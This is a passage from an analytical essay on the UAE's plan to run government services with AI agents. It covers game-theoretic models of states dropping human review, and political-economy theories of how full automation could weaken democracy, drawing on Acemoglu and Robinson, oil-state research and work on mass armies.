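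The government is training all 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the project, said that training would count towards promotions, appointments and performance evaluations. He wants the 80,000 to be as productive as 800,000, and said that AI frees people rather than replacing them. But if each employee did the work of ten, 8,000 could handle today's workload. The other 72,000 would keep their jobs only if the government found more work for them or chose to retain them anyway.

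Senior officials have an even stronger incentive to adopt AI quickly. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, Sheikh Mohammed wrote that the government would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. A minister who keeps human approval for residency applications because the software makes too many mistakes will lose marks for speed of adoption. She may gain some for quality, but only if the assessors count wrongly refused applications.

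Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless in the Taipei Times (2026). They argue that speed of adoption is a measure for vendors and doesn't suit a government, which owes people a duty of care. They also warn that an AI agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one person.

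Officials have described the remaining human role in ways that are hard to reconcile. In January, three months before the announcement, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that takes a series of actions "without human intervention". By August, officials had adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The Week (2026) describes AI getting more freedom to carry out and coordinate work, while officials set priorities and judge "consequential matters".

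These statements are compatible if people set policy and AI decides ordinary cases. Much then depends on who decides which cases are consequential. A residency renewal is routine for a ministry that handles thousands, but in an example that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give, a refusal caused by an employer's badly formatted filings would make a migrant worker effectively undocumented.

In September the UAE Cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisers that analyse proposed policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and make recommendations to ministers. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Ministers still have the final say, so the AI augments their work, but how much they add to its recommendations will depend on how closely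 they read them.

So far the government has mostly prepared to replace staff. It launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes tools that help staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the query. Middle East AI News reports that 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints in June to build their own agents, and in September the project moved into its implementation phase.

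On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and two days later the government named 17 technology partners. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include at least halving the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies. In May Al Gergawi had aimed to make complex decisions ten times as fast, a 90% cut in time. The two targets may cover different work, but the later one is much easier to meet.

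The UAE government appears to have already dropped the human step from some decisions. A technology supplier told The National (2026) that it processes two million decisions a day within the government. Checking each one for five minutes would take about 20,800 full-time reviewers, equal to roughly a quarter of the federal workforce. Many of these decisions are probably small steps in handling a document, which nobody would want to check for five minutes. But at that volume, people can approve only a small selection.

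### Rivalry between states

Leaders may drop review because they expect other states to do it first. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, told officials in May that governments that fall behind risk a widening gap in capability. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh think the UAE's plan will put pressure on other governments to follow, since the country presents itself as a digital model. The Week discusses what India might learn from the plan, but concludes that AI could assemble evidence and recommend action while people still review consequential decisions.

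A simple game shows how rivalry could lead two states to drop human review even if both would prefer to keep it. Each state decides whether to keep review. Higher numbers are better for the state that gets them.

| | State B keeps review | State B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| State A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

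If government B keeps human review, government A gets a payoff of 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no ill will or misunderstanding on either side.

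However, states face this choice more than once, so if one drops review now, its rival may respond by dropping it later. Let *w* be the weight that each state gives to the next round compared with the current one. At *w* = 0.5, a point next round is worth half a point now. Suppose each state keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good.

A state that keeps review gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that drops it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping review is at least as good if

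3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. At *w* = 0.8, keeping review is worth 15 and dropping it is worth 12. At *w* = 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and dropping it about 4.9.

Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to drop review, dropping it is still its best response, however patient it is. Restraint also fails if both know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by dropping review in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

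The weight *w* also falls if a government thinks the contest could end soon. A government that sees a 60% chance that whoever is ahead this year will win for good can give next year a weight of at most 0.4, even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. Talk of a decisive AI race can therefore make restraint harder, whether or not the race is real.

Each state must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when a human signature can remain after it has become a formality. If a state can drop review for two rounds before its rival notices, it gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the weight it must place on future payoffs to keep review in place rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Agreements between states could help by making violations easier to detect.

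The game does not apply if the reliability a state gains from review is worth more than the speed it loses. Unreviewed software might sometimes freeze the army's payroll or mistake an airliner for a missile. If a state therefore gets a payoff of 3 with review and 2 without it, whatever its rival does, both states will keep review because it benefits them. Whether this holds depends on the error rates of the software and the reviewers, so it can change as the software improves.

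Many government tasks also involve no rival. If the UAE pays housing support faster than Norway does, Norwegians are no worse off. The numbers fit cyber defence or intelligence much better, where a few minutes' delay can let an opponent win. In a benefits office, fear of falling behind is more likely to be about prestige, rankings or investment, and a government can choose to ignore those.

### Rulers who want predictable subordinates

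A minister who secretly orders caseworkers to refuse every tenth claim has what economists call a principal–agent problem, because he is giving the task to people who have their own information and interests. AI could let rulers avoid this problem. Al Gergawi told UAE officials that an AI agent was like an extra team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done".

Al Gergawi was explaining the technology's convenience, so his words are weak evidence that his government wants to remove officials who might object. Rulers with that motive have little reason to announce it, so good evidence would be hard to find in any country. The motive is therefore less well documented than the wish to save money, which officials discuss openly.

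Even so, the effect on secrecy could be large. Suppose each person who knows about the minister's order has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. With 300 caseworkers, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 99.8%. If the minister needs only ten engineers to change the software, the chance falls to about 18%. These figures are rough because real officials influence one another, but a ruler who needs fewer accomplices runs a smaller risk of exposure.

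People can also want predictable officials for democratic reasons. Voters who elect a government to raise housing support don't want caseworkers to block it, and a Dutch student who arrived by car would have been better off if officials had applied the rules as written. But the same obedience would also help a minister who secretly cuts support.

Obedient software has drawbacks for rulers as well. A caseworker's complaints about a new rule may give the minister useful information, and a human official can take the blame when the rule fails. Rulers also come to depend on whoever designs and supplies the system, as the Dutch grants office came to depend on the people who wrote its code.

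### Why the step is hard to restore

A government that wants to restore human review needs people who can do the work. Suppose a benefits office that once had 500 caseworkers now has ten, and each can train two recruits a year, who can then train others. Its staff would triple each year, reaching 270 after three years and 810 after four, so recovery would take more than three years even with unlimited money and no resignations. If all ten had already retired, the office would have to start with manuals and any former staff it could persuade to return.

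The work may also have changed. When people did it, the office recalculated the driver's payment twice a year. Software can do it every week, as his hours change. Restoring human approval at that pace would require 26 times as many decisions as before. Going back to two recalculations a year would leave him short of money in slow months, so he might well oppose a reform meant to protect him.

The UAE plan includes this kind of rebuilding from the start. According to Dubai Media Office, the goal is to redesign "government policies, processes, and procedures based on AI capabilities". FedAI will also let ministries share AI systems, which reduces costs. But once a housing ministry's system relies on automatic answers from the tax and immigration systems, a person in one ministry who takes a day to approve each request delays all three ministries.

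Jedlička describes the general process as lock-in, in which sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate make an early choice hard to reverse. His example is railway gauges. Before the Civil War, railways in the United States used more than twenty incompatible track widths, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. After that, a railway with a different width would have been cut off from most of the network, however good its track was.

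In the rivalry game, a state that wanted to restore review would also have to persuade its rival to do so at the same time. Once both states have dropped review, each gets 2, and a state that restores it alone gets 1. A single accident or false alarm could therefore end human review for a long time, even if both states would prefer to restore it.

Governments have nevertheless reversed some automation. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses' assessments of home care with algorithms, which cut some disabled people's care by 20% to 50%. Courts eventually ordered the states to stop using the systems, but some patients had already suffered avoidable complications. A benefits office might find it harder to return to human decisions, because nurses still train and work outside government, while few people outside a benefits office learn how to decide a housing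 claim.

### Why replacement may be slow, partial or interrupted

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that many jobs will be hard to automate even if AI can do most of their tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. Employers can split a weak bundle and give parts of it to AI, but splitting a strong one destroys value because its parts depend on shared context, responsibility or coordination. Whether AI can take over completely also depends on regulation and on whether people want a human to do the job.

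Monge applies this argument to government. He cites Alan Turing Institute research that found generative AI could support activities that take up about 41% of public sector working time in Britain. The figure for teachers is 49%, but he doubts AI will replace them soon, because their work relies on relationships in and around the classroom.

He gives three reasons why many other government jobs are strong bundles. Officials often find out what the problem is only by talking to residents and colleagues. Having to explain a decision also helps an official understand the case, and some of that understanding is lost if one person decides and another explains. Finally, the human contribution is hard to separate from the AI's. An AI may write 80% of a minister's briefing, while an adviser who knows the minister improves it most by cutting a paragraph and adding a sentence.

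This is a good reason to expect the UAE to find its second 25% harder than its first. But it offers less protection to the offices where most citizens deal with the state. Monge thinks AI could in theory already process benefit claims by itself, and that an official remains answerable for each decision because the law requires it. If so, caseworkers stay in the process only because of a legal requirement, which a legislature can quickly remove.

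Some strong bundles may also weaken as automation spreads, because the judgement and relationships that protect one person's job can depend on other people keeping theirs. The adviser is valuable partly because she knows when to raise a proposal and which department will object to it. If AI systems in every department prepare the objections, her knowledge of her colleagues becomes less useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect delay for a different reason. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They also note that many systems used for high-stakes predictions about people, such as whether they will reoffend, still rely on fairly simple statistical methods.

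The UAE's first seven months fit this view reasonably well, since ministries spent much of that time surveying their services, training staff and choosing suppliers. Most democracies would probably take longer, because the UAE's government has strong central control and is grading ministers on speed. Anthropic quickly handed its programming over to Claude, which is evidence against this view, but the company could do so without changing any laws or consulting ministries. AI may also shorten the delay by redesigning procedures and rewriting old software, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory.

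Slow replacement would give people more time to notice problems and maintain skills, but it wouldn't necessarily stop at a mix of human and automated decisions. The Dutch grants office automated slowly and still reached the point where no official decided ordinary grants.

Jedlička thinks something is likely to interrupt the process. He argues that people act on what they expect AI to do, so resistance can begin well before they have lost their influence. He points to strikes in the creative industries, where the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. But he expects workers and firms that depend on AI to form a bloc that supports it. In the UAE, federal employees whose promotions depend on learning to use AI agents could easily join that bloc.

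Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of regulation and social protection may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly. This is a strong objection to any forecast that every state will follow the same path. Where states are not rivals, one can keep human review, and its neighbours can hire its experienced staff if their own automation fails. But in cyber defence or intelligence, divergence may leave the more careful state with the payoff of 1, and its leaders will then have to decide how long they can accept it.

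## States that no longer depend on citizens' work and taxes

If AI can decide a delivery driver's housing claim, it may one day make his deliveries too. He would then earn no wages for the state to tax, and the state would need him as little as it needs the caseworkers it used to employ. He would still have a vote, but rulers may have given people like him the vote because they needed or feared them. If so, rulers may have little reason to let him keep it once they no longer need or fear him.

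### Why rulers shared power

The most influential account of why rulers shared power is *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They divide society into a small, rich elite and a much larger group of poorer citizens. Democracy lets the citizens tax the elite, so the elite has good reason to oppose it, yet elites themselves created most democracies.

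In the chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from laws and institutions, from *de facto* power, which comes from what a group can do by force. Before the reform of 1832, less than 10% of British adults could vote. The rest had no de jure power, but a large enough crowd has de facto power even if none of its members can vote.

An elite that faces mass protest can repress the protesters, buy them off or share power with them. It gives up less by buying them off than by sharing power, but citizens can usually act together only for a short time, for example during a depression or after a lost war. Suppose an unelected government promises housing support while protesters fill the capital, then cancels it the next year, after they have gone home. Protesters who expect this will not accept the promise.

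In this theory, democracy is a promise of future redistribution that the rich cannot easily break. The vote is a better offer because people can still use it after they have gone home, and an elite can take it back only by overthrowing institutions that the citizens now help to run.

### When a revolt pays

In the simplest form of the model, θ (theta) is the share of all income that goes to the rich, and μ (mu) is the share that a revolt would destroy. Citizens gain from a revolt if

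θ > μ

Without a revolt, the citizens together have 1 − θ of total income. After a successful revolt, they take everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. The revolt makes them better off if 1 − μ > 1 − θ, which simplifies to θ > μ.

Imagine a country of 100 people with a total income of 100. Ten rich people receive 40 of it, so their share, θ, is 0.4, and the other ninety split 60. Then AI takes over most paid work, and the income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI. If total income stays the same and θ rises to 0.9, the ninety split only 10.

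| Share that a revolt destroys (μ) | What the ninety have after a revolt | Change when θ = 0.4 | Change when θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 | +10 | +60 |
| 0.50 | 50 | −10 | +40 |
| 0.80 | 20 | −40 | +10 |
| 0.95 | 5 | −55 | −5 |

Before automation, citizens gain from a revolt only if it destroys less than 40% of income. Automation raises that threshold to 90%, which strengthens the motive to revolt. Anyone who expects citizens to lose this source of power therefore has to show that the share of income a revolt destroys (μ) would also rise.

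Acemoglu and Robinson use μ for both how much of the economy citizens would be unable to run after a revolt and how hard a revolt is to organise. Automation could raise both. Citizens who seize a data centre, unlike those who seize a farm, may be unable to use it because the software runs abroad or needs a key that only its owner has. People without jobs also have no workplace to organise in, and automated police, the subject of the next section, could make any revolt much harder.

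But μ could also fall. After past revolutions, the new rulers often struggled because managers and engineers had fled. Citizens with capable AI of their own would need those people much less.

The formula also omits strikes. Acemoglu and Robinson list them among the threats that can force an elite to make concessions, but the condition θ > μ covers only a full revolt. A strike costs the elite money even if the workers could never run the economy themselves. Full automation would end that threat whatever happened to μ, so the model probably understates what workers would lose.

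It may overstate how angry they would be, because it compares only shares of income. If automation also raised total income from 100 to 1,000, the ninety would share 100, two-thirds more than before, even with θ at 0.9. In theory, a revolt would still raise their income, but people with comfortable homes may not risk their lives for a larger share.

### When a coup pays

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, citizens have little to gain from revolt, so the elite concedes nothing. When inequality is very high, citizens have a strong motive to revolt, but democratic taxes would take so much from the elite that it prefers repression to sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why elites in El Salvador and white South Africans resisted democracy for so long.

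The elite makes a similar comparison when it considers a coup against an existing democracy. Let φ (phi) be the share of income that a coup would destroy, δ (delta) the rich's share of the population, and τ (tau) the tax rate that citizens choose. Taxation wastes a share *C*(τ) of total income, and the government divides the remaining revenue equally among everyone. A coup pays if

φ < [τ(θ − δ) + δ*C*(τ)] / θ

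The right-hand side is the fraction of their income that the rich lose to democratic redistribution, so they gain from a coup that would cost them less.

Suppose that taxing at rate τ wastes τ²/2 of total income. In the country of 100 people, the poorer ninety would then choose a tax rate of 33% before automation and 89% after it. Redistribution would cost the rich 26% of their income before automation and 83% after it. A coup that destroys 30% of their income would therefore leave them worse off than redistribution before automation, but much better off after it.

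Citizens can try to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes. Parties in El Salvador did something similar in the 1990s, when they moderated their redistribution plans because they feared the army. But here the rich have to trust the citizens' promise. If they think a promise to end redistribution has only an even chance of lasting, they still expect to lose about 42% of their income after automation, so a coup that costs them 30% would leave them better off.

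Coups may also do less damage to the economy that their leaders take over. Acemoglu and Robinson expected democracy to grow safer as economies came to rely on people's skills, because violence easily destroys skills and governments find them hard to tax. Skilled people can flee or stop working after a coup. An automated factory would keep running, so φ, the loss from a coup, could fall just as θ rises.

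Acemoglu and Robinson thought that rich democracies were secure enough to withstand a marginal increase in redistribution, but a jump in θ from 0.4 to 0.9 is far from marginal. In their model, owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from taxes and so less reason to overthrow the government. This may be a safeguard, since AI software is easy to move. But a democracy that cannot tax the main source of income has little to offer people who no longer earn wages, and Acemoglu and Robinson warn that a democracy that delivers nothing to its citizens may not bring stability.

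### How well the theory fits the past

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. They estimated the risks of revolution and coup from a leader's health and experience, the state of the economy and the existing institutions, then used those risks to predict how institutions would change. This approach includes threats that never led to an uprising, which a count of revolutions would miss.

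Other evidence suggests that fear of the poor is only one reason countries become democracies. Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) examined transitions between 1980 and 2000 case by case. Conflict over distribution played a part in just over half of the moves to democracy, and conflict between elites and masses drove less than a third of the moves away from it. The condition for a coup therefore describes a real danger, but most of the democracies that fell in that period did so for other reasons.

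Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that a group's shared interest in revolt does not make its members act, because each person would rather stay at home and let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss this problem and treat it as one cause of a high μ. But that makes μ very hard to measure, since a high μ can always explain why a country had no revolt.

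Women's suffrage also fits the theory less well. Acemoglu and Robinson say their mechanism probably explains votes for men better than votes for women, which came as gender roles changed and women entered the workforce. Half of the electorate may therefore have gained the vote without anyone fearing that they would revolt.

States have also often coerced workers because they needed them. Guatemala's landowners relied on forced labour until 1945 and resisted democracy partly because it threatened that system. In Costa Rica, where smallholders grew the coffee, democracy has lasted since 1948. Roughly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. The economy could not run without them, but they have no vote and the government can deport them.

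These cases weaken the simplest form of the dependence argument. Workers gained much more influence where they could refuse to work without being forced or replaced. Automation would remove a reason to give workers a say, but also a reason to coerce them.

### Forecasts of democratic decline

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel applied the theory to automation in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). He begins by noting that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all were dictatorships until democracy spread over the last two hundred. Other trends have lasted about two centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and the witch-hunts of early modern Europe.

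Garfinkel then points to industrialization to explain why the last two centuries were different. It moved elite wealth from land, which a government can divide among farmers, to factories, which it cannot easily split up. Factory owners also benefited from public schools, and workers who crowded into cities could threaten the owners more effectively. Garfinkel expects full automation to undo much of this. Strikes would be pointless, education would no longer benefit the owners of capital, and many people would live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. This would give the poor more reason to demand redistribution and the rich more reason to prevent it.

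Garfinkel estimates about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years than today. This assumes that at least a million people exist then and that people still largely govern themselves, so it excludes futures in which humanity has died out or AI has taken control. The estimate does not cover whether democracy will survive this century.

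The historical half of Garfinkel's argument is weaker. Christianity and Islam have spread for well over a thousand years without a reversal, as he notes, and he does not count how often long trends end. Existing institutions might also preserve democracy through a short period of danger. Garfinkel accepts that the length of that period matters a lot, but doubts that inertia could protect democracy for centuries once the conditions that produced it are gone.

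In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) finds three reasons why elites shared power: economic growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor, the need for soldiers and war taxes, and the rising value of educated workers. He finds that democracies then lasted because they grew richer, won more wars and made better use of information. He cites a study estimating a gain of about 20% in income per head after a country becomes democratic.

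Von Knebel thinks AI could weaken all six of democracy's advantages over autocracy, and that the advantage in handling information is the most likely to vanish. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but a future dictator's AI might. It is less certain that democracies have an economic advantage at all. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies innovate less, but other studies found no such link.

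Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. Heavily armed populations are not more likely to live in democracies, and Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's help to remove Muammar Gaddafi. However, gun ownership is a poor measure of what elites feared, since a general strike requires no guns. He himself mentions that Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

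This disagreement affects what to expect from automation. If fear of revolt created democracy, then democracy's future depends mainly on μ, which automation could raise or lower. If elites shared power because they needed educated workers and soldiers, automation removes that reason even if revolts stay as easy as before.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones, until governments and companies have little reason to invest in people. For example, even a government that cares only about revenue will pay for a child's schooling if it costs 120,000 euros and later brings in an extra 200,000 in taxes. If AI pushes wages down so far that the extra tax is only 20,000, the same government loses 100,000 on every child it educates.

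Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme outcome in which elites could have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. He calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad. He also expects governments to become dependent on AI companies, which could hurt a country by withholding their services, much as workers do in a national strike. Some of the power that workers lose would then pass to those companies rather than to the state.

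Pensioners give us good reason to doubt the simplest form of the intelligence curse. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on their pensions than on almost any other programme. Politicians do this because pensioners vote, and because most other voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. So a government can look after people whose labour it doesn't need, as long as elections still decide who governs. But pensioners have always shared the electorate with workers the state needed, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked.

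### What oil states show

Some governments, called *rentier states*, already get most of their income from sources that require few workers, such as oil, and tax their people little. If the dependence argument is right, these states should be less democratic than others at the same level of income.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences in income. The pattern was not confined to the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for a say in government, oil money pays for security forces, and oil brings growth without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil producers in the developing world were 50%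 more likely than other developing states to be autocratic.

Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because oil states differ from others in many ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy when it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data that go back to 1800 for some countries. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests, countries became slightly more democratic.

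Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took over their oil industries, and after that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely. This is plausible, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his citizens only if he gets the money. But the theory fits the data only from a date chosen after the fact, so it deserves less confidence than one that fits the whole period.

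Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) avoids some of these problems by studying oil discoveries, whose size depends more on geology than on politics. He estimated that thirty years after a discovery of 100 billion barrels, a country's democracy score is almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend. Few countries have found that much oil. If the effect is proportional, a discovery of 10 billion barrels would lower the score by about two points.

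Norway found oil in 1969, more than fifty years after all its men and women had gained the vote, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. The government puts oil revenue into a public fund, and under a rule from 2001 it aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return. It still taxes its people heavily. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades, funded largely by oil, before Hugo Chávez's government began to dismantle its institutions after 1999, though by then incomes had been falling for about twenty years.

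Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can survive large oil revenues. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, because oil and gas usually make up only about a fifth of its economy. Most Norwegians have jobs, and the state depends on their taxes. In the example with θ at 0.9, ordinary people's work would bring in at most a tenth of total income.

AI could make a ruler less dependent on citizens than oil does. A ruler with oil money still has to hire teachers, engineers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order, while a ruler with capable AI might need far fewer of them. But private companies own most advanced AI, so its profits don't automatically go to the government. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, a government would stop depending on its citizens only if it owned the AI or could tax its owners.

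Some rentier states provide for their people. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free schooling, health care and public jobs. Von Knebel expects that such autocracies could be the most stable of all, because they would have the popular support that has helped democracies. The delivery driver might live quite well in such a state, but he could not vote the government out if it cut his housing support.

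### Why rich democracies have survived

The best evidence against these forecasts is that rich democracies have hardly ever fallen. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *Modernization* (1997). Democracies with incomes below $1,000 per head had an expected lifespan of about eight years, compared with about a hundred for those between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy with an income above $6,055 per head, Argentina's level in 1975, fell.

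Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports the same pattern over a longer period. Democracies broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of the breakdowns happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. Treisman (2021) estimates from historical data that the risk of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low.

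The record since 2007 includes a possible exception. V-Dem, a Swedish research project that rates political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although Hungary's income was well above Boix's threshold. Others disputed this because opposition parties could still compete in elections. Even if V-Dem was right, one exception among so many rich democracies would leave the general pattern intact.

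Whether the pattern would survive automation depends on why income protects democracy. Boix's main explanation is that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it, so the rich in a wealthy country are less desperate to avoid taxes. This would still be true if their wealth came from AI. But income might also have protected democracy because rich countries in the twentieth century were fairly equal, or because their economies depended on educated workers. In either case, the protection would disappear as automation spread.

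Boix doubts that income is merely a proxy for equality, partly because a study of all sovereign countries since 1900 found that high levels of development cancel the harm inequality does to democratic stability. But the study could not include a rich democracy in which most people's work had no market value, because none has ever existed. The closest cases are the small Gulf monarchies, which were never democracies.

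Boix also expects elections to correct some of the damage. If AI makes many voters poorer, politicians who want to win will offer them retraining, transfers or limits on the technology. This works only while politicians answer to voters, and he sees reason to worry that they won't. The richest 0.01% of American households supplied between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. AI companies that need few workers may also resist paying for schools.

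Values could also protect democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that people may care about democracy for its own sake, but they think its economic effects matter more. If the rich would give up a fifth of their income to live in a free country, a coup would have to offer them that much more to tempt them. Nobody has a good measure of how much they would give up.

Democracy can also survive in conditions that would never have created it. Przeworski and Limongi found that higher income did little to turn dictatorships into democracies but helped existing democracies survive. Later work has disputed the first finding, but Norway and the Gulf monarchies fit both. All have had large oil incomes, and each has largely kept the kind of government it had when it found oil.

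The same is true in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If θ is 0.9 and μ is 0.95, a revolt would leave citizens worse off, so a ruling elite would have no reason to grant them the vote. But if citizens already had the vote, they could keep it by taxing moderately. At a tax rate of 20%, redistribution would cost the rich about 18% of their income, so a coup that destroys 30% of it would no longer benefit them.

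Such a tax would leave the ninety poorer citizens with about 24 out of a total income of 100, down from 60 before automation. If automation also raised total income to 1,000, they would have about 242, and the ten richest would still have 738. Economic growth could therefore make restraint much easier for voters to accept. Public ownership of AI could also help by lowering θ directly. But the rich would know that voters who chose a 20% tax this year could choose 80% at the next election.

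If the rich staged a coup, the citizens would probably not get their democracy back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson describe how very unequal countries can swing between dictatorship and democracy, because each crisis gives the poor another chance to threaten the elite. With μ at 0.95, a crisis would not give them that chance, because even a successful revolt would leave them with half of what they had.

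## Coercion without human soldiers and police

An elite that wants to stage a coup or put down a revolt needs armed people, who limit what it can do in two ways. They come from the population, so the elite has to keep at least part of the population content enough to serve. They can also refuse orders, and unlike caseworkers who refuse a minister's order, they are armed.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the most abusive systems in history relied on people, who therefore kept some influence over them. AI could end that reliance and the influence that came with it. How much the public would lose depends on how well soldiers and police have protected it so far, and their record is mixed.

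### Mass armies and the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, explain the vote as a reward for fighting. An elite can conscript soldiers, but it can't easily observe how hard they fight. Soldiers who expect to be as poor after victory as after defeat have little reason to risk their lives. The elite can promise them some of its income, but like the protesters in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, they may not trust it to keep the promise once the danger has passed. The elite may therefore have to give them the vote.

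In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, elites are most likely to extend the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is slight, they would rather risk defeat than concede anything. If it is severe, angering their soldiers by breaking a promise of money would be too dangerous, so the soldiers believe the promise and elites can keep the vote to themselves. The argument applies only to mass conscript armies, so an elite that hires a small professional army has no such reason to share power.

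Ticchi and Vindigni point out that many countries adopted universal suffrage around the two world wars, including Austria and Sweden in 1918, Germany and the Netherlands in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, which weakens the list as evidence that fighting a war led countries to extend the vote.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues ran a better test in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018). They examined 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men in 47 of those country-years. The researchers estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, after accounting for income, inequality, oil revenue and other differences.

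| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Neither war nor conscription made much difference alone, but together they made an extension of the vote about eight times as likely. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that rulers were compensating conscripts. Conscription had no clear link with votes for women, which fits this explanation because nearly all conscripts were men. Conscription also had no link with other steps towards democracy, such as ending a monarch's control over who forms the government. If rulers had been giving in to armed men, those men would probably have demanded more than the vote, especially once they came home.

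Other researchers put more weight on fear of revolution. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted* (2009) covers the whole world and concludes that the poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution widened the suffrage, and some evidence that war did too. The two causes are hard to separate, because a government losing a war usually has reason to fear a revolution.

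The military reason for sharing power may have been weakening for some time. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers lived largely off the land they marched through. Railways let states put up to a tenth of their population in the field. From about 1970, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made such armies less useful, although Onorato and colleagues are less sure of their evidence for this.

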